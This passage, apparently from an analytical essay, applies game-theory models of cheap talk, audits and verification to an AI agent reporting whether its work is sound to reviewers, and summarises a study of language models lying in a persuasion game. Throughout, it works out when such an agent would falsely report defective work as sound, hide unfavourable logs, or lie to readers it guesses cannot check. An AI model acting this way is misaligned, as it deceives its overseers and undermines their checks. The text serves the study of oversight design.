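Suppose the engineer's bias is 0 and the manager's is 1/2. In private, the agent can tell the engineer the exact quality, because they want the same thing, but it can tell the manager nothing, because his bias is above the limit of 1/4 for informative cheap talk. In public, the average bias is 1/4, so neither learns anything, which is a case of subversion. Suppose instead that the engineer wants 1/2 less than the agent and the manager wants 1/2 more. Neither can learn anything in private, but their average bias is 0, so a public report can reveal the exact quality. If the agent tells the truth, its loss is 1/4 + 1/4 = 0.5. If it overstates quality by 0.1, the engineer's budget moves closer to what the agent wants and the manager's moves further away, for a loss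 of 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52. Understating quality by 0.1 gives the same loss.

The average is again weighted by how much the agent cares about each reviewer. Suppose losses are squared and the biases are 0 for the engineer and 1/2 for the manager. If the agent put three-quarters of the weight on the engineer, the average bias would be 1/8, and a public report with two intervals would be possible. With three-quarters on the manager, the average would be 3/8, and a public report would be useless. If both reviewers have the same bias, averaging changes nothing, so a public report is no better or worse than private ones.

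Between these extremes, a public report can help one reviewer and hurt the other. When the engineer's bias is still 0 and the manager's is between 1/4 and 1/2, the engineer learns everything from private reports and the manager learns nothing, while both learn from a public report which of two intervals the quality is in. Goltsman and Pavlov find that the agent prefers the public report when the manager's bias is near 1/4 and private ones when it is near 1/2. The switch comes at about 0.29. The agent's loss equals the sum of the reviewers' losses plus a constant, so the same switch minimises the reviewers' total loss. The engineer would still prefer private reports throughout this range.

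### Using both channels

An agent can also say some things in public and others in private. Goltsman and Pavlov work through an example with biases of 0 for the engineer and 1/4 for the manager. The agent announces publicly whether quality is above or below 0.732. If quality is above 0.732, the agent also privately tells the engineer the exact figure. Otherwise the agent says nothing more.

| Arrangement | Agent's loss | Engineer's loss | Manager's loss |
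|---|---|---|---|
| Private reports | 0.146 | 0 | 0.083 |
| Public report | 0.135 | 0.036 | 0.036 |
| Public announcement, then a private report to the engineer | 0.129 | 0.033 | 0.034 |

The combination is better than a purely public report for the agent and both reviewers. The public announcement stops the agent from giving the two reviewers contradictory accounts. Suppose quality is 0.8. The manager responds to "above" with 1.116 and to "below" with 0.616. The agent prefers 0.616, so in private it would tell him "below". In public, the same lie would also make the engineer respond with 0.366 instead of 0.8. The agent's total loss would then be 0.222, compared with 0.100 if it told the truth.

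The arrangement depends on leaving the engineer poorly informed after "below", even though she and the agent want the same thing. The agent would then like to tell her more, and she would have every reason to believe it. But if the agent always did so, it would no longer lose anything with her by saying "below", and the manager could not believe the announcement. Goltsman and Pavlov acknowledge that such an equilibrium may look unnatural for that reason. It is easier to sustain when the private channel is sometimes unavailable.

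Combining a public report with a private one can help even when both reviewers have a bias of 1/4, a level at which neither kind of report can convey anything alone. For example, the agent tells both reviewers whether the quality is extreme (below 0.021 or above 0.932) or ordinary, and privately tells one of them which extreme it is. Both reviewers want larger budgets than the agent does, so an agent with middling work is tempted to claim that quality is very low. The reviewer who heard that claim would set a budget of 0.26, but the other would know only that quality was extreme, which usually means very high, and would choose 0.99. The agent's expected loss falls from 0.292 to 0.266. Goltsman and Pavlov compare this to a firm that meets its lender only when business is very good or very bad. Shareholders can see that the two are meeting but don't hear what is said.

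### When only some approvals are needed

In both of these models each reviewer decides separately and the agent cares about every decision. Many organisations instead accept work once enough reviewers have approved it. Salcedo (2019), in *Persuading part of an audience*, showed that a sender who needs only some of its audience can gain credibility by telling the truth to some reviewers and lying to others. His main example is a politician who needs a bare majority. Voters will support her if they think she is more likely than not to be good, and they initially put the probability between 1/3 and 1/2. She speaks to each voter privately. If she is good, she tells all of them so. If she isn't, she tells a random bare majority that she is and tells the rest the truth. A voter who is told she is good knows this may be a lie, but he is more likely to hear it when it is true. In a large electorate,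 that is enough to win his vote, so she wins whether or not she is good.

The same scheme would work on engineers. Suppose a company releases a change as soon as one of four engineers approves it, and all four have the running example's threshold of 0.9. The agent wants the release and doesn't care about further approvals. When the work is sound, it tells all four. When the work is defective, it tells one engineer, picked at random, that the work is sound and tells the other three the truth. Each engineer hears "sound" on only a quarter of defective jobs, just under her break-even share of 0.26. When she hears it, her confidence rises to about 0.903 and she approves, which earns her 0.025 per job on average instead of nothing. But every defective change gets the one approval it needs and is released. With three engineers, the share would be 1/3, her confidence would reach only 0.875, and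 the scheme would fail. It would also fail if the four compared messages, or if the agent had to send them all the same report, because it could no longer lie to just one of them.

Salcedo's scheme requires the agent to be indifferent to approvals beyond the number it needs. Du, Li and Xu (2026), in *Going Public*, drop that indifference and get nearly the opposite result. In their model, a chairperson publicly chooses a test of a project, sees the result privately and decides whether to propose the project, at some loss to herself. If she does, she sends messages to the committee members, and the project goes ahead if at least *k* of them approve. Each member has a small chance of voting at random, so any single vote might be decisive. Once she proposes, the chair therefore always wants one more approval, and when messages are private she sends each member whichever message is most likely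 to win it. Members learn nothing from these messages beyond the fact that she made a proposal. She could achieve the same outcome by making the same proposal with an empty public statement.

Public messages sometimes do strictly better when two members are what Du and colleagues call "conflicting allies", meaning that each shares some interests with the chair but they favour the project under different conditions. In a two-member example, one approval is enough and the state is equally likely to be anything from −1 to 1. The chair gains the value of the state if the project goes ahead. One member approves if he expects the state to be at least 0.6, and the other if he expects it to be at most 0.4.

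When the state is positive, the chair's test shows whether it is between 0.15 and 0.65. If it is, the expected state is 0.4, and otherwise it is 0.6. Either result wins exactly one vote when announced publicly, so she has no reason to misreport it. In private she would tell each member whichever result would win his vote, so neither would believe her. Her best option then is to propose only when the state is above 0.2. If we ignore the small cost of proposing and the random votes, she expects 0.25 from public messages and 0.24 from private ones.

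| Model | How decisions combine | Value to the sender of an extra approval | Better channel for the sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farrell and Gibbons | Each reviewer decides separately | Depends on the reviewer and the state | Either |
| Goltsman and Pavlov | Each reviewer chooses a number separately | Not applicable | Either, or a combination |
| Salcedo | Sender needs only some reviewers | Nothing beyond the number needed | Private |
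| Du and colleagues | Project needs *k* approvals | Always positive once she proposes | Public, at least weakly |

Salcedo also assumes that reviewers are identical and that each cares only about his own decision, while the committee members in *Going Public* disagree and are all affected by the collective decision. Whether the sender can commit in advance to how it will report matters too. Du and colleagues note that earlier work on voting found private messages better for a sender who can.

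For the four engineers, which result applies depends on whether the agent values a second approval. It would if an approving engineer might change her mind, and the agent would then tell all four that the defective work is sound. Their confidence after "sound" would fall back to 0.7 and they would hold. A system that gains nothing from approvals beyond a quota can therefore more easily get defective work approved through private messages than one that always gains from more. These rankings are based on the sender's payoff, and a channel that helps an agent get its way may be worse for the people who live with the result.

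### What people do in the laboratory

Battaglini and Makarov (2010), in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, tested the five Farrell–Gibbons cases on 48 Princeton students. A computer tossed a fair coin, and the sender saw the result and sent the message "Heads" or "Tails", true or not. The receiver then chose between two actions. The students played 18 rounds in pairs, then 20 rounds in groups of three, in which one message went to both receivers. Groups and roles changed at random every round. Each three-person game combined two of the two-person games, so the researchers could measure the effect of adding a receiver.

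In their subversion game, for example, the sender's gains in each state were 10 from one receiver and −15 from the other. An uninformative message would match the coin half the time, so the theory predicts a 50% truth rate wherever honesty isn't an equilibrium.

| Case | True messages, alone with receiver 1 | Alone with receiver 2 | In public | Prediction in public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full communication | 97.2% | 95.8% | 100% | 100% |
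| One-sided discipline | 95.8% | 72.2% | 92.2% | 100% |
| Mutual discipline | 43.1% | 62.5% | 93.8% | 100% |
| Subversion | 97.2% | 72.2% | 79.7% | 50% |
| No communication | 72.2% | 62.5% | 56.3% | 50% |

The senders' behaviour fitted the theory in all ten comparisons between a public game and one of its two private parts. Mutual discipline had the largest effect. Subversion was weaker than predicted, because senders predicted to be uninformative still told the truth about four times in five. Senders also told the truth more often than predicted in most of the private games with a conflict of interest, as in earlier experiments.

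Receivers' behavior fitted the theory in eight of the ten comparisons. The clearest exception was the one-sided discipline game, where 92.2% of messages were true but the receiver in conflict with the sender acted on them only 17.2% of the time. Battaglini and Makarov suggest that these receivers considered only their own conflict with the sender and ignored the other receiver, whose presence kept the sender honest. That can't be the whole explanation, because receivers who faced the same conflict alone followed the message 55.6% of the time. When the message went to both receivers, most of those in conflict with the sender did the opposite of what a true message called for. A manager could likewise reject an honest report because he knows that the agent would like to mislead him.

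Mistakes became less common as the students gained experience in the three-person rounds. Receivers learned fastest in games where they would reach opposite conclusions by considering only their own relation with the sender and by considering the whole game. But these students knew the payoffs and played repeatedly. A manager rarely knows what an agent gains from the engineer's decision, so he usually can't work out whether her presence makes the report more or less credible.

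The size of the effect is also uncertain. Drugov, Hernán-González and colleagues (2013), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences: An Experiment*, also found that public communication disciplined senders, but much less than the theory predicts. In both experiments, as in the theory, the receivers' payoffs were independent of each other. Li and Peeters dropped that assumption in *Cheap talk with multiple strategically interacting audiences*. Their sender was an established firm with a reason to understate demand to two potential competitors, each affected by the other's entry. Senders conveyed more truth than predicted and receivers picked it up, but the receivers' entry decisions were no more efficient than they could have been without communication.

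## How does the chance of being checked change what is reported?

An agent can often attach proof to a report, and a reviewer who doubts it can often inspect the work. From here on, we assume that the engineer and the manager get separate reports, so neither reviewer affects what the agent tells the other.

### Evidence the agent can withhold

Suppose the agent has a test log that it can attach or leave out but cannot alter. The log shows the quality of the change, and the manager initially considers every quality from 0 to 1 equally likely. He releases the change to a share of customers equal to the quality he expects, and the agent tries to make that share as large as possible.

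If the manager treated a missing log as uninformative, he would choose 0.5. The agent would then attach the log whenever quality was above 0.5, so a missing log would mean quality below 0.5, and the manager would cut his response to 0.25. The agent would then have a reason to attach any log showing quality above 0.25, which would lower the manager's response to a missing log again. The process ends only when the agent shows every log except the very worst. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published this argument in 1981, and economists call the process unraveling. Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026) point out in *Verification Required* that unraveling depends on evidence being easy to provide and verify.

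It also depends on the manager knowing that a log exists, a condition that Ronald Dye examined in 1985. Suppose 20% of jobs produce no log, whatever their quality, and the agent can't prove that a log is missing for that reason. If the manager responds to a missing log with *s*, the agent withholds any log showing less than *s*. His response is correct when

$$s=\frac{0.2(0.5)+0.8s(s/2)}{0.2+0.8s}$$

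which gives *s* = 0.31. The agent therefore hides every log below 0.31 among the jobs that never had one, and about 55% of missing logs are deliberate omissions. The company could fix this by having its own software record a log for every job. The manager would then know that a log existed and could treat its absence as bad news.

### What a check is worth

Many claims come without proof, so the reviewer has to check them to find out whether they are true. Suppose the reviewer again chooses between approving and holding, and the agent always reports sound work as sound. When the work is defective, the agent gets 0 for reporting honestly. If it falsely claims the work is sound, it gains *B* = 1 if the reviewer approves without checking and loses *P* = 4 if the reviewer checks. Checking reduces the reviewer's payoff by 0.45 and always reveals whether the work is sound.

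Let μ be the reviewer's belief that the work is sound after reading "sound". A reviewer who checks approves only sound work, which brings μ*G* on average before the cost of the check. A reviewer who doesn't check gets either μ*G* − (1 − μ)*L* from approving or 0 from holding, whichever is larger. The difference is what the check is worth:

$$\text{value of a check}=\min\{\mu G,\ (1-\mu)L\}$$

If the reviewer would otherwise hold the work, the check is worth μ*G* because it allows sound work to be approved. If the reviewer would otherwise approve the work, the check is worth (1 − μ)*L* because it stops defective work. The check is worth most at the acceptance threshold, where the reviewer is indifferent between approving and holding, and its value falls to zero as the reviewer becomes certain.

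### How often the engineer checks and the agent lies

If the agent never lied, the engineer would be certain that work reported as sound was sound. A check would be worth nothing to her, so she wouldn't check, and the agent would gain by lying. If the agent always lied about defective work, a report of "sound" would leave her belief that the work was sound at 0.7. A check would then be worth 0.7 to her, so she would check every time, and the agent would lose 4 on each lie. Neither pattern is an equilibrium, so the agent must lie about some of its defective work and the engineer must check some of the reports.

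The agent will mix lies and honest reports only if both earn it the same. If the engineer checks a share *x* of "sound" reports, this requires

$$(1-x)B-xP=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad x=\frac{B}{B+P}=\frac15$$

The engineer will check some reports and approve others unchecked only if a check is worth exactly what it costs. With a cost of *c*, this requires

$$(1-\mu)L=c,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \mu=1-\frac{c}{L}=0.95$$

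By Bayes' rule, the engineer's belief that a job reported as sound really is sound equals 0.95 when the agent reports 7/57, or about 12%, of its defective jobs as sound. Out of 1,000 jobs, 300 are defective, and the agent calls about 37 of those sound. The engineer catches about 7 of the 37 and approves the rest.

The manager never checks. Even if the agent always reports defective work as sound, he believes that work reported as sound has a 0.7 chance of being sound, so a check is worth only 0.3 to him. If the agent were more honest, a check would be worth less. The agent therefore reports all its defective work to him as sound, and he approves everything.

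| | Engineer | Manager |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a check at a belief of 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Share of "sound" reports checked | 20% | 0% |
| Share of defective work reported as sound | 12% | 100% |
| Reviewer's average result per job | 0.37 | 0.40 |

The manager still does slightly better than the engineer, because he loses so little from a bad approval. If he could hire a checker for 0.2, he too would have 20% of the reports checked, and the agent would lie to him about 58% of its defective work.

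### Why a bigger penalty doesn't reduce lying

In equilibrium, how often the engineer checks depends only on the agent's gains and losses. How often the agent lies depends on the engineer's loss from approving bad work, the cost of a check and how often the work is sound.

| Change to the engineer's example | Share of "sound" reports checked | Share of defective work reported as sound |
|---|---|---|
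| None | 20% | 12% |
| Agent loses 9 instead of 4 when caught | 10% | 12% |
| Engineer loses 18 instead of 9 from a bad approval | 20% | 6% |
| A check costs half as much | 20% | 6% |

A larger penalty reduces lying at first. But the engineer then has less reason to check, so she checks less often until lying is worthwhile again. The company ends up doing fewer checks, and the reports are no more honest. In this kind of model, a higher speeding fine likewise leads to fewer patrols and just as much speeding.

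Better work can also make the agent less honest about its failures. A check is worth making only if at least 5% of the "sound" reports the engineer receives are false. If 90% of the work were sound instead of 70%, the agent would have to lie about 47% of its defective jobs to reach that threshold. Out of 1,000 jobs, false claims would rise from 37 to 47, even though defective jobs would fall from 300 to 100. If more than 95% of the work were sound, the engineer would stop checking, and the agent would report every defective job as sound.

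These results assume that both sides adjust to each other. If a model always reports the same share of its defective work as "sound", checks don't change its behavior, and their only benefit is what they reveal. If that share were 10%, a check would be worth 0.37 to the engineer, and she should never check. If it were 50%, a check would be worth 0.82, and she should check every "sound" report.

### Committing to a rate of checks

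The engineer would do much better if she could bind herself to check slightly more than 20% of "sound" reports. Lying would then lose the agent a little on average, so it would tell the truth. She would approve all the sound work and pay for a check on about one job in seven, which would earn her

$$0.7-0.7(0.2)(0.45)\approx0.64$$

per job instead of 0.37. The manager would also get 0.64, up from 0.40, because the size of a reviewer's loss no longer matters once the reports are honest. Without commitment, he wouldn't pay more than 0.3 for a check. With it, the policy would be worth having even if each check cost him 2.

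But these checks never find anything. After a year of clean results, the engineer could start skipping them to save 0.45 each time, and an agent that expected this would start lying. Townsend (1979) avoids this problem in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* by assuming that the parties agree in advance when a check will happen. In one reading of his model, a firm learns its own profit, but an outside investor can learn it only through a costly audit. Before anyone knows the profit, they agree on which results will lead to an audit and what the firm will pay in each case.

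If each result must either always or never lead to an audit, the best contract looks like ordinary debt. The firm either pays a fixed amount without an audit or says that it can't pay and is always audited. The firm has no reason to lie under this contract, but audits still happen because the parties agreed to them. Townsend then gives an example in which auditing such claims at random is better, since a certain audit deters more than necessary. In the running example, checking every "sound" report would also keep the agent honest, but the engineer would earn only 0.39. Townsend adds that if the loss from being caught could be made severe enough, audits could be extremely rare, though never absent. An agent that lost 99 when caught would need only a 1% chance of a check to stay honest.

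Mookherjee and Png (1989) found in *Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution* that random audits are best in very general circumstances, and that taxpayers should get a reward when an audit finds them truthful. This reward can replace part of the payoff from an unchecked claim. Suppose an approval is worth 0.8 to the agent without a check and 2 when a check confirms the report. If the engineer checks one report in six, sound work still earns the agent 1 on average, but an unchecked lie now earns only 0.8. A checking rate of 1/6 is then enough to deter lying, compared with 1/5 without the reward.

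Reviewers can also delegate the decision about which reports to check. In Melumad and Mookherjee's *Delegation as Commitment* (1989), a government delegates its audit policy to an official and pays the official according to publicly known totals. This simple scheme does as well as full commitment, whereas a government that keeps the authority and commits only to the same totals does worse. A software company could have a script select one "sound" report in five at random and block the release until someone has checked it. The company would also need to make sure that the checks catch defects. If a check had only an 80% chance of catching defective work, the script would have to select one report in four. If the chance were below 20%, even checking every report wouldn't deter lying.

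A reviewer sometimes does better by committing not to inspect what was done. *Do Actions Speak Louder than Words?* (Anderlini, Gerardi and Lagunoff, 2014) models a decision-maker who acts on private information and sends a message to a second decision-maker, who then chooses her own action. Suppose the first wants both actions to be larger than the second does. If she will inspect his action, he has an extra reason to make it larger, because a large action suggests that the facts call for another one. When their disagreement is big enough, she does better to rely on his message alone, even if inspection is free. Similarly, an AI agent that wanted both a large rewrite and a large budget for follow-up work could enlarge the rewrite to make the follow-up look necessary.

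In the same model, inspection is better if each side wants only its own action to be larger. The agent would then have a reason to make the rewrite bigger, because it prefers a bigger one, and a reason to make it smaller, to limit the follow-up.

### What an AI system loses when a check exposes it

A deployed model with fixed weights doesn't get a lower score when the engineer catches it lying. It acts as if *P* were 4 only if training penalised exposed lies that heavily and the resulting behaviour carries over to her jobs. Developers can retrain, restrict or replace a system, but this deters lying only if the system has learned behaviour that avoids those outcomes.

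*P* is the difference between what the agent gets for an honest admission and what it gets for an exposed lie. If a grader gives zero for a failed task whether or not the agent admits the failure, *P* is zero. The agent then gains (1 − *x*)*B* on average by lying, which is positive unless the reviewer checks every report, so it is better off lying even when the chance of a check is 95%.

With *P* at zero, the engineer has to check every "sound" report, and the agent neither gains nor loses by lying. It may lie about any share of its defective work from 12% to 100%. At 100%, the engineer earns 0.25 per job, the same as if she ignored the reports and checked everything. The manager would earn at most 0.39 by committing to check every "sound" report, slightly less than he gets by approving everything without checking.

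Giving even a little credit for honesty reduces how often reviewers must check reports to deter lying. If the reward is 1 for approval, 0.2 for an honest admission and 0 for an exposed lie, they must check 80% of reports, compared with 100% if an honest admission gets no reward.

### Checking the claim instead of the work

*Cheap talk and Lie detection* (Sadakane and Tam, 2022) shows how a penalty can also come from what the reviewer concludes after catching a lie. In its model, the sender knows a quality between 0 and 1 and always wants the receiver's response to be as high as possible, while the receiver wants the response to match the quality. The sender makes a claim with a literal meaning, such as "quality is at least 0.5". At a cost *c*, the receiver can check whether the claim is true, but exposing a lie doesn't reveal the actual quality.

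In their worked example, every quality is equally likely and *c* is 25/288, or about 0.087. The sender claims "at least 0.5" when this is true and also when quality is below 0.25. In between, it truthfully says "between 0.25 and 0.5", and the receiver never checks that claim. A third of the "at least 0.5" claims are lies. The receiver responds as follows:

| Claim and result of the check | Receiver's response |
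|---|---|
| "At least 0.5", checked and true | 0.75 |
| "At least 0.5", unchecked | 0.54 |
| "At least 0.5", checked and false | 0.125 |
| "Between 0.25 and 0.5" | 0.375 |

If the sender cares only about the average response, the receiver checks 40% of the "at least 0.5" claims. A false claim then gets a response of 0.54 with probability 0.6 and 0.125 with probability 0.4, for an average of 0.375. The modest claim gets the same response, so a sender with middling work has no reason to exaggerate. A receiver that caught an exaggeration would assume the work was of the worst kind, so a sender with quality 0.4 would get 0.125, a loss even though nobody imposed a penalty.

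That loss disappears if the check reveals the exact quality, because a receiver who catches a lie can then respond to the work's true quality. Sadakane and Tam prove that, with such a check, the receiver checks every claim if checking costs less than the variance of quality, and never checks and learns nothing if it costs more. This is the running example with *P* at zero. At a cost of 0.04, the receiver loses 0.04 by checking every claim, but only 0.029 in the best equilibrium with the less revealing check.

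The best equilibrium for the receiver is more precise than the worked example. When quality is high, the sender states it exactly. When quality is low, the sender makes one of the same exact claims, which the receiver checks at random. When quality is in the middle, the sender makes a vague claim that isn't worth checking. The middle range covers 40% of the scale when the checking cost is 0.04, and the sender lies less than 10% of the time whatever the checking cost.

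The information from each check is worth exactly what the check costs, so the receiver gains only because checking deters lies. The same is true in the engineer's equilibrium. She gets 0.5 from a "sound" report whether or not she checks it. She does better than the 0.25 she would get by checking every job only because the agent usually admits its defects. Their condition for an equilibrium with checks also resembles hers. The cost of checking has to be low enough, and the receiver's initial opinion of the work can't be too high. If that opinion were too high, too few claims would be false to justify checking any.

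Comparing an agent's claims with the record of its actions is a check of this kind. It could show that the agent never opened a file it claimed to have read without showing whether the code is sound, and it often takes less work than testing the code. But it deters lying only if the engineer, after catching a lie, assumes the worst about the code and doesn't test it. If she usually went on to test it, an agent with middling work would have less to fear from being caught.

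An honest report can also tell a reviewer where to look. In Ball and Gao's *Checking Cheap Talk*, the receiver can check one part of the work before accepting or rejecting the whole, and the sender prefers the same decision whatever the facts. The sender can still credibly say which parts are best, and both can gain from this. If the engineer opened the module the agent named as its best and found it poor, she could infer that the others were no better.

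### Language models that mix checkable and uncheckable claims

Mahmud and colleagues built a game called MixTalk to test how language models handle checkable and uncheckable claims. The sender sees 12 or 24 facts about a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car, half of them checkable. It chooses which facts to state and adds a short persuasive statement. Each fact it states slightly lowers its payoff. The receiver can make two to four checks when there are 12 facts and three to eight when there are 24. Each check lowers the receiver's payoff, and some checks are unreliable. The receiver then estimates every fact, and more accurate estimates raise its payoff.

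The sender benefits from accurate estimates of some facts and from high estimates of others. If a fully reliable check contradicts any of the sender's claims, the sender loses its whole reward for persuasion in that round. Both models know these rules. The researchers paired five models in every combination of sender and receiver across 30 versions of the game, with 90 rounds per pairing at each game size. In the table, the payoffs are averages across the small and large games, and the other columns come from the small games.

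| Model | Payoff as sender | Payoff as receiver | Distortion of checkable facts | Distortion of uncheckable facts | Spending on checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.46 | −0.09 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.03 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.33 |

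Three of the five models distorted uncheckable facts more than checkable ones, as the theory would suggest. Gemini-3-Flash distorted checkable facts slightly more, and GPT-4.1-mini didn't distort anything. The prompt told senders to persuade in order to maximise their payoff, so these figures show how the models lie under instruction and are little evidence of how candid they are otherwise.

Mahmud and colleagues conclude that skill as a sender and skill as a receiver are "largely inverse". That fits Kimi-K2-Thinking and Gemini-3-Flash, but GPT-4.1-mini did badly in both roles. It seems to have done badly as a receiver because it checked too much. It estimated the facts about as accurately as the other models but spent more than twice as much on checks as any of them in the small games.

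The researchers also reran the game with Grok-4.1-Fast as the sender and GPT-5-mini as the receiver under two other sets of rules. When they removed all checks, Grok-4.1-Fast lied much more about both kinds of fact. When the receiver automatically saw the truth of anything the sender disclosed, Grok-4.1-Fast mostly stopped lying but left out unfavourable facts. The receiver's estimates were most accurate under this rule and least accurate without checks. The reruns tested only one pair of models. The version without checks also made claims free, so removing the checks may not explain the whole increase in lying.

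Leaving facts out should hurt the sender if the receiver assumes that missing facts are unfavourable. In the large games, every sender omitted at least half of the facts, weighted by importance. Yet as receivers, Kimi-K2-Thinking, Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-4.1-mini estimated the missing facts to be close to the average they would have expected before reading anything. This could be a mistake, but it could also be reasonable, because the game charged senders for each claim and a missing fact might have been either unfavourable or just not worth stating.

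In a final experiment, Mahmud and colleagues told Grok-4.1-Fast how often the most successful receivers had checked each kind of claim and suggested a limit on its spending. In the large games, its spending on checks fell by almost 19% and its payoff rose by 6.5%, with no loss of accuracy. But the researchers reused the senders' original messages, so the senders could not respond to the new pattern of checks. In the engineer's equilibrium, an agent that noticed such a cut would lie more.

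## Do reviewers who can check protect those who cannot?

When the engineer and the manager received separate reports, the engineer's checks did not protect the manager. The agent lied to the engineer about only 12% of its defective work, but to the manager about all of it. If they read the same report, the agent can't lie to the manager without also lying to the engineer.

### One checker and many readers

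Suppose one report goes to the engineer and *n* managers. If the work is defective and the engineer doesn't check it, an agent that lies gains 1 from each reader who approves, or *n* + 1 in total. If she does check, she holds the work and the agent loses 4, however many people read the report. The managers' response depends on whether they hear her findings before they decide.

If she keeps her findings to herself, the managers approve anyway, and the agent still gains *n* from them. When she checks a share *x* of "sound" reports, the agent does equally well by lying and by telling the truth if

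$$(1-x)(n+1)+x(n-4)=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad x=\frac{n+1}{5}$$

If her findings reach everyone, the managers hold too, and an exposed lie gains the agent nothing:

$$(1-x)(n+1)-4x=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad x=\frac{n+1}{n+5}$$

| Managers | Checking rate needed, private findings | Checking rate needed, shared findings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 40% | 33% |
| 3 | 80% | 50% |
| 4 | 100% | 56% |
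| 5 | Impossible | 60% |
| 20 | Impossible | 84% |

With five managers and private findings, the agent still gains 5 − 4 = 1 from a lie that the engineer is certain to catch, so no amount of checking deters it from lying. With shared findings, the rate of checking needed to deter lying rises toward 100% as managers are added, but never reaches it.

As long as deterrence is possible, extra readers don't change how often the agent lies. The engineer's loss from bad work and the cost of a check haven't changed, so the agent still lies about its defective work 12% of the time. The managers read the same reports, so it now lies to them only as often as it lies to her. Each manager's average result rises from 0.40 per job to 0.66 if the engineer keeps her findings private, and slightly higher if he hears about the lies she catches.

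The engineer gains nothing from protecting the managers. She checks more often than before, but her average result stays at 0.37. When there are five or more managers and findings are private, the agent lies about all its defective work and she checks every report. Her result falls to 0.25, while the managers return to 0.40. She would then be better off with a report of her own.

Separate reports take away the managers' protection even if the engineer shares everything she finds. The agent can truthfully tell her that a job is defective while telling the managers that it is sound. She then holds the job without checking it, so she has no finding to share. She could restore the managers' protection by forwarding her copy of the report, because they would see that it contradicts theirs.

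These results assume that the loss stays at 4 as the audience grows. If the agent lost 4 for every reader it lied to, a checking rate of 20% would be enough with shared findings. With private findings, the required rate would be (*n* + 1)/(4*n* + 5), which is always below 25%. A developer who made the penalty for a false report proportional to the number of readers could therefore protect a large audience with a single checker.

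### When the agent can guess who is reading

Many reports have only one reader. Suppose a company picks that reader at random after the agent has written the report. The agent then responds to the overall chance of a check, which has to be at least 20% to deter lying. An engineer who receives half of the reports must check 40% of those she gets. If she receives less than 20% of the reports, checking every one she gets isn't enough.

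Reviewers who can check reports protect those who can't only if the agent can't tell who the reader will be. Suppose an engineer who can check and a manager who can't each receive half of the reports, and the wording of each request gives the agent a clue about who will read the report. The agent does best to lie mainly when the clue points to the manager.

| Accuracy of the clue | Engineer's "sound" reports checked | Defective work reported as sound to the engineer | Defective work reported as sound to the manager |
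|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no better than chance) | 40% | 12% | 12% |
| 60% | 50% | 12% | 18% |
| 70% | 67% | 12% | 29% |
| 90% | 22% | 12% | 90% |
| 100% | 20% | 12% | 100% |

The engineer can compensate by checking more as long as the agent's accuracy in telling engineers from managers is no higher than 80%. Above that, a reader who looks like a manager is so unlikely to be the engineer that the agent would lie to such readers even if she checked everything she received. At 90%, her checks deter the agent only from lying to readers who look like engineers, which takes fewer checks.

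Removing the clue would lower the manager's figure from 90% to 12%. To remove it, the company could use one standard request for every job, finalize the text of the report before choosing a reader, and sometimes let the engineer submit requests from a manager's account. Follow-up questions are harder to disguise, since someone who asks about a particular function can probably read code. These measures help only if the system adjusts its reports to the reader, which experiments can test.

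### Where a limited number of checks should go

Hiding the reader's identity can backfire when checks are scarce. Suppose ten managers each receive a report on a different job, and the company can check only one of the ten reports. If it picks that report at random, each has a 10% chance of being checked, which is too low to deter lying, so the agent reports every job as sound. The one check is then worth 0.3 on average, because a manager gains that much from learning the truth about a single job.

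The company could instead announce that it will check just over 20% of the "sound" reports sent to seven named managers and none of the others. The agent would stop lying to the seven, who would each gain 0.3 per job, or 2.1 in total. Only 70% of their jobs would come with a "sound" report, so the checks would still average about one for every ten jobs. The other three managers would be no worse off than if nobody checked anything. So a company should hide who is reading if it can check more than a fifth of all "sound" reports. Otherwise, it should choose which managers to protect and tell the agent who they are.

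Which readers to protect depends on how much each reader gains from honest reports and how much the agent gains from that reader's approval. A reader's gain depends on their own stakes. It is 0.3 per job for a manager but 0.7 for the shop owner with the online checkout, who has the engineer's threshold of 0.9 but cannot read code. The agent's gain determines how many checks are needed. If the agent gained 3 instead of 1 from the shop owner's approval, the company would have to check 43% of the reports he receives instead of 20%, and each check would do hardly more good than checking a report to a manager.

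A reviewer who can check reports may not bother if she has less to lose from a wrong approval than someone who can't check. Suppose the engineer, like the manager, lost only 1 from approving defective work. She would never find checking worthwhile, although the shop owner would gladly pay for a check. The owner should choose which reports to check and pay her to check them. His results would then match the engineer's in the original example, with 20% of his "sound" reports checked and the agent lying about 12% of its defective work.

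### Readers who take reports at face value

So far, every reader has known how often the agent lies, but checks also protect readers who believe every report. If the agent always wrote "sound", a shop owner who believed it would approve every job and lose 2.0 per job on average. Sharing a public report with an engineer who can deter most lies would raise his result to 0.37, the same as hers.

An expert who sees through exaggeration without exposing it can have the opposite effect. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, study a sender who wants a somewhat higher response than the facts justify and whose audience includes people who believe every claim literally. Suppose again that *t* is the quality of the work, *b* is the agent's bias, and each reader wants to choose a number equal to *t*. A share α of readers are credulous. If there is no upper limit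 on quality, the agent's report is

$$m=t+\frac{b}{\alpha}$$

The strategic readers know the formula, so they subtract *b*/α from *m* and choose correctly. The credulous readers choose *m*, which is too high. The average response is *t* + *b*, which is what the agent wants, so an agent that cares only about the average has no reason to change its report. To reach that average, the agent has to mislead each credulous reader more when there are fewer of them.

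The same formula holds if the agent cares about each reader's response separately, but for a different reason. Suppose half the readers are credulous and the bias is 0.12. The strategic readers respond 0.12 below the agent's ideal, so the agent wants to raise their response. But the credulous readers respond to the inflated figure, and more inflation pushes them further above the ideal. The two effects balance when the credulous readers are 0.12 above the ideal, so the agent inflates its report by 0.24.

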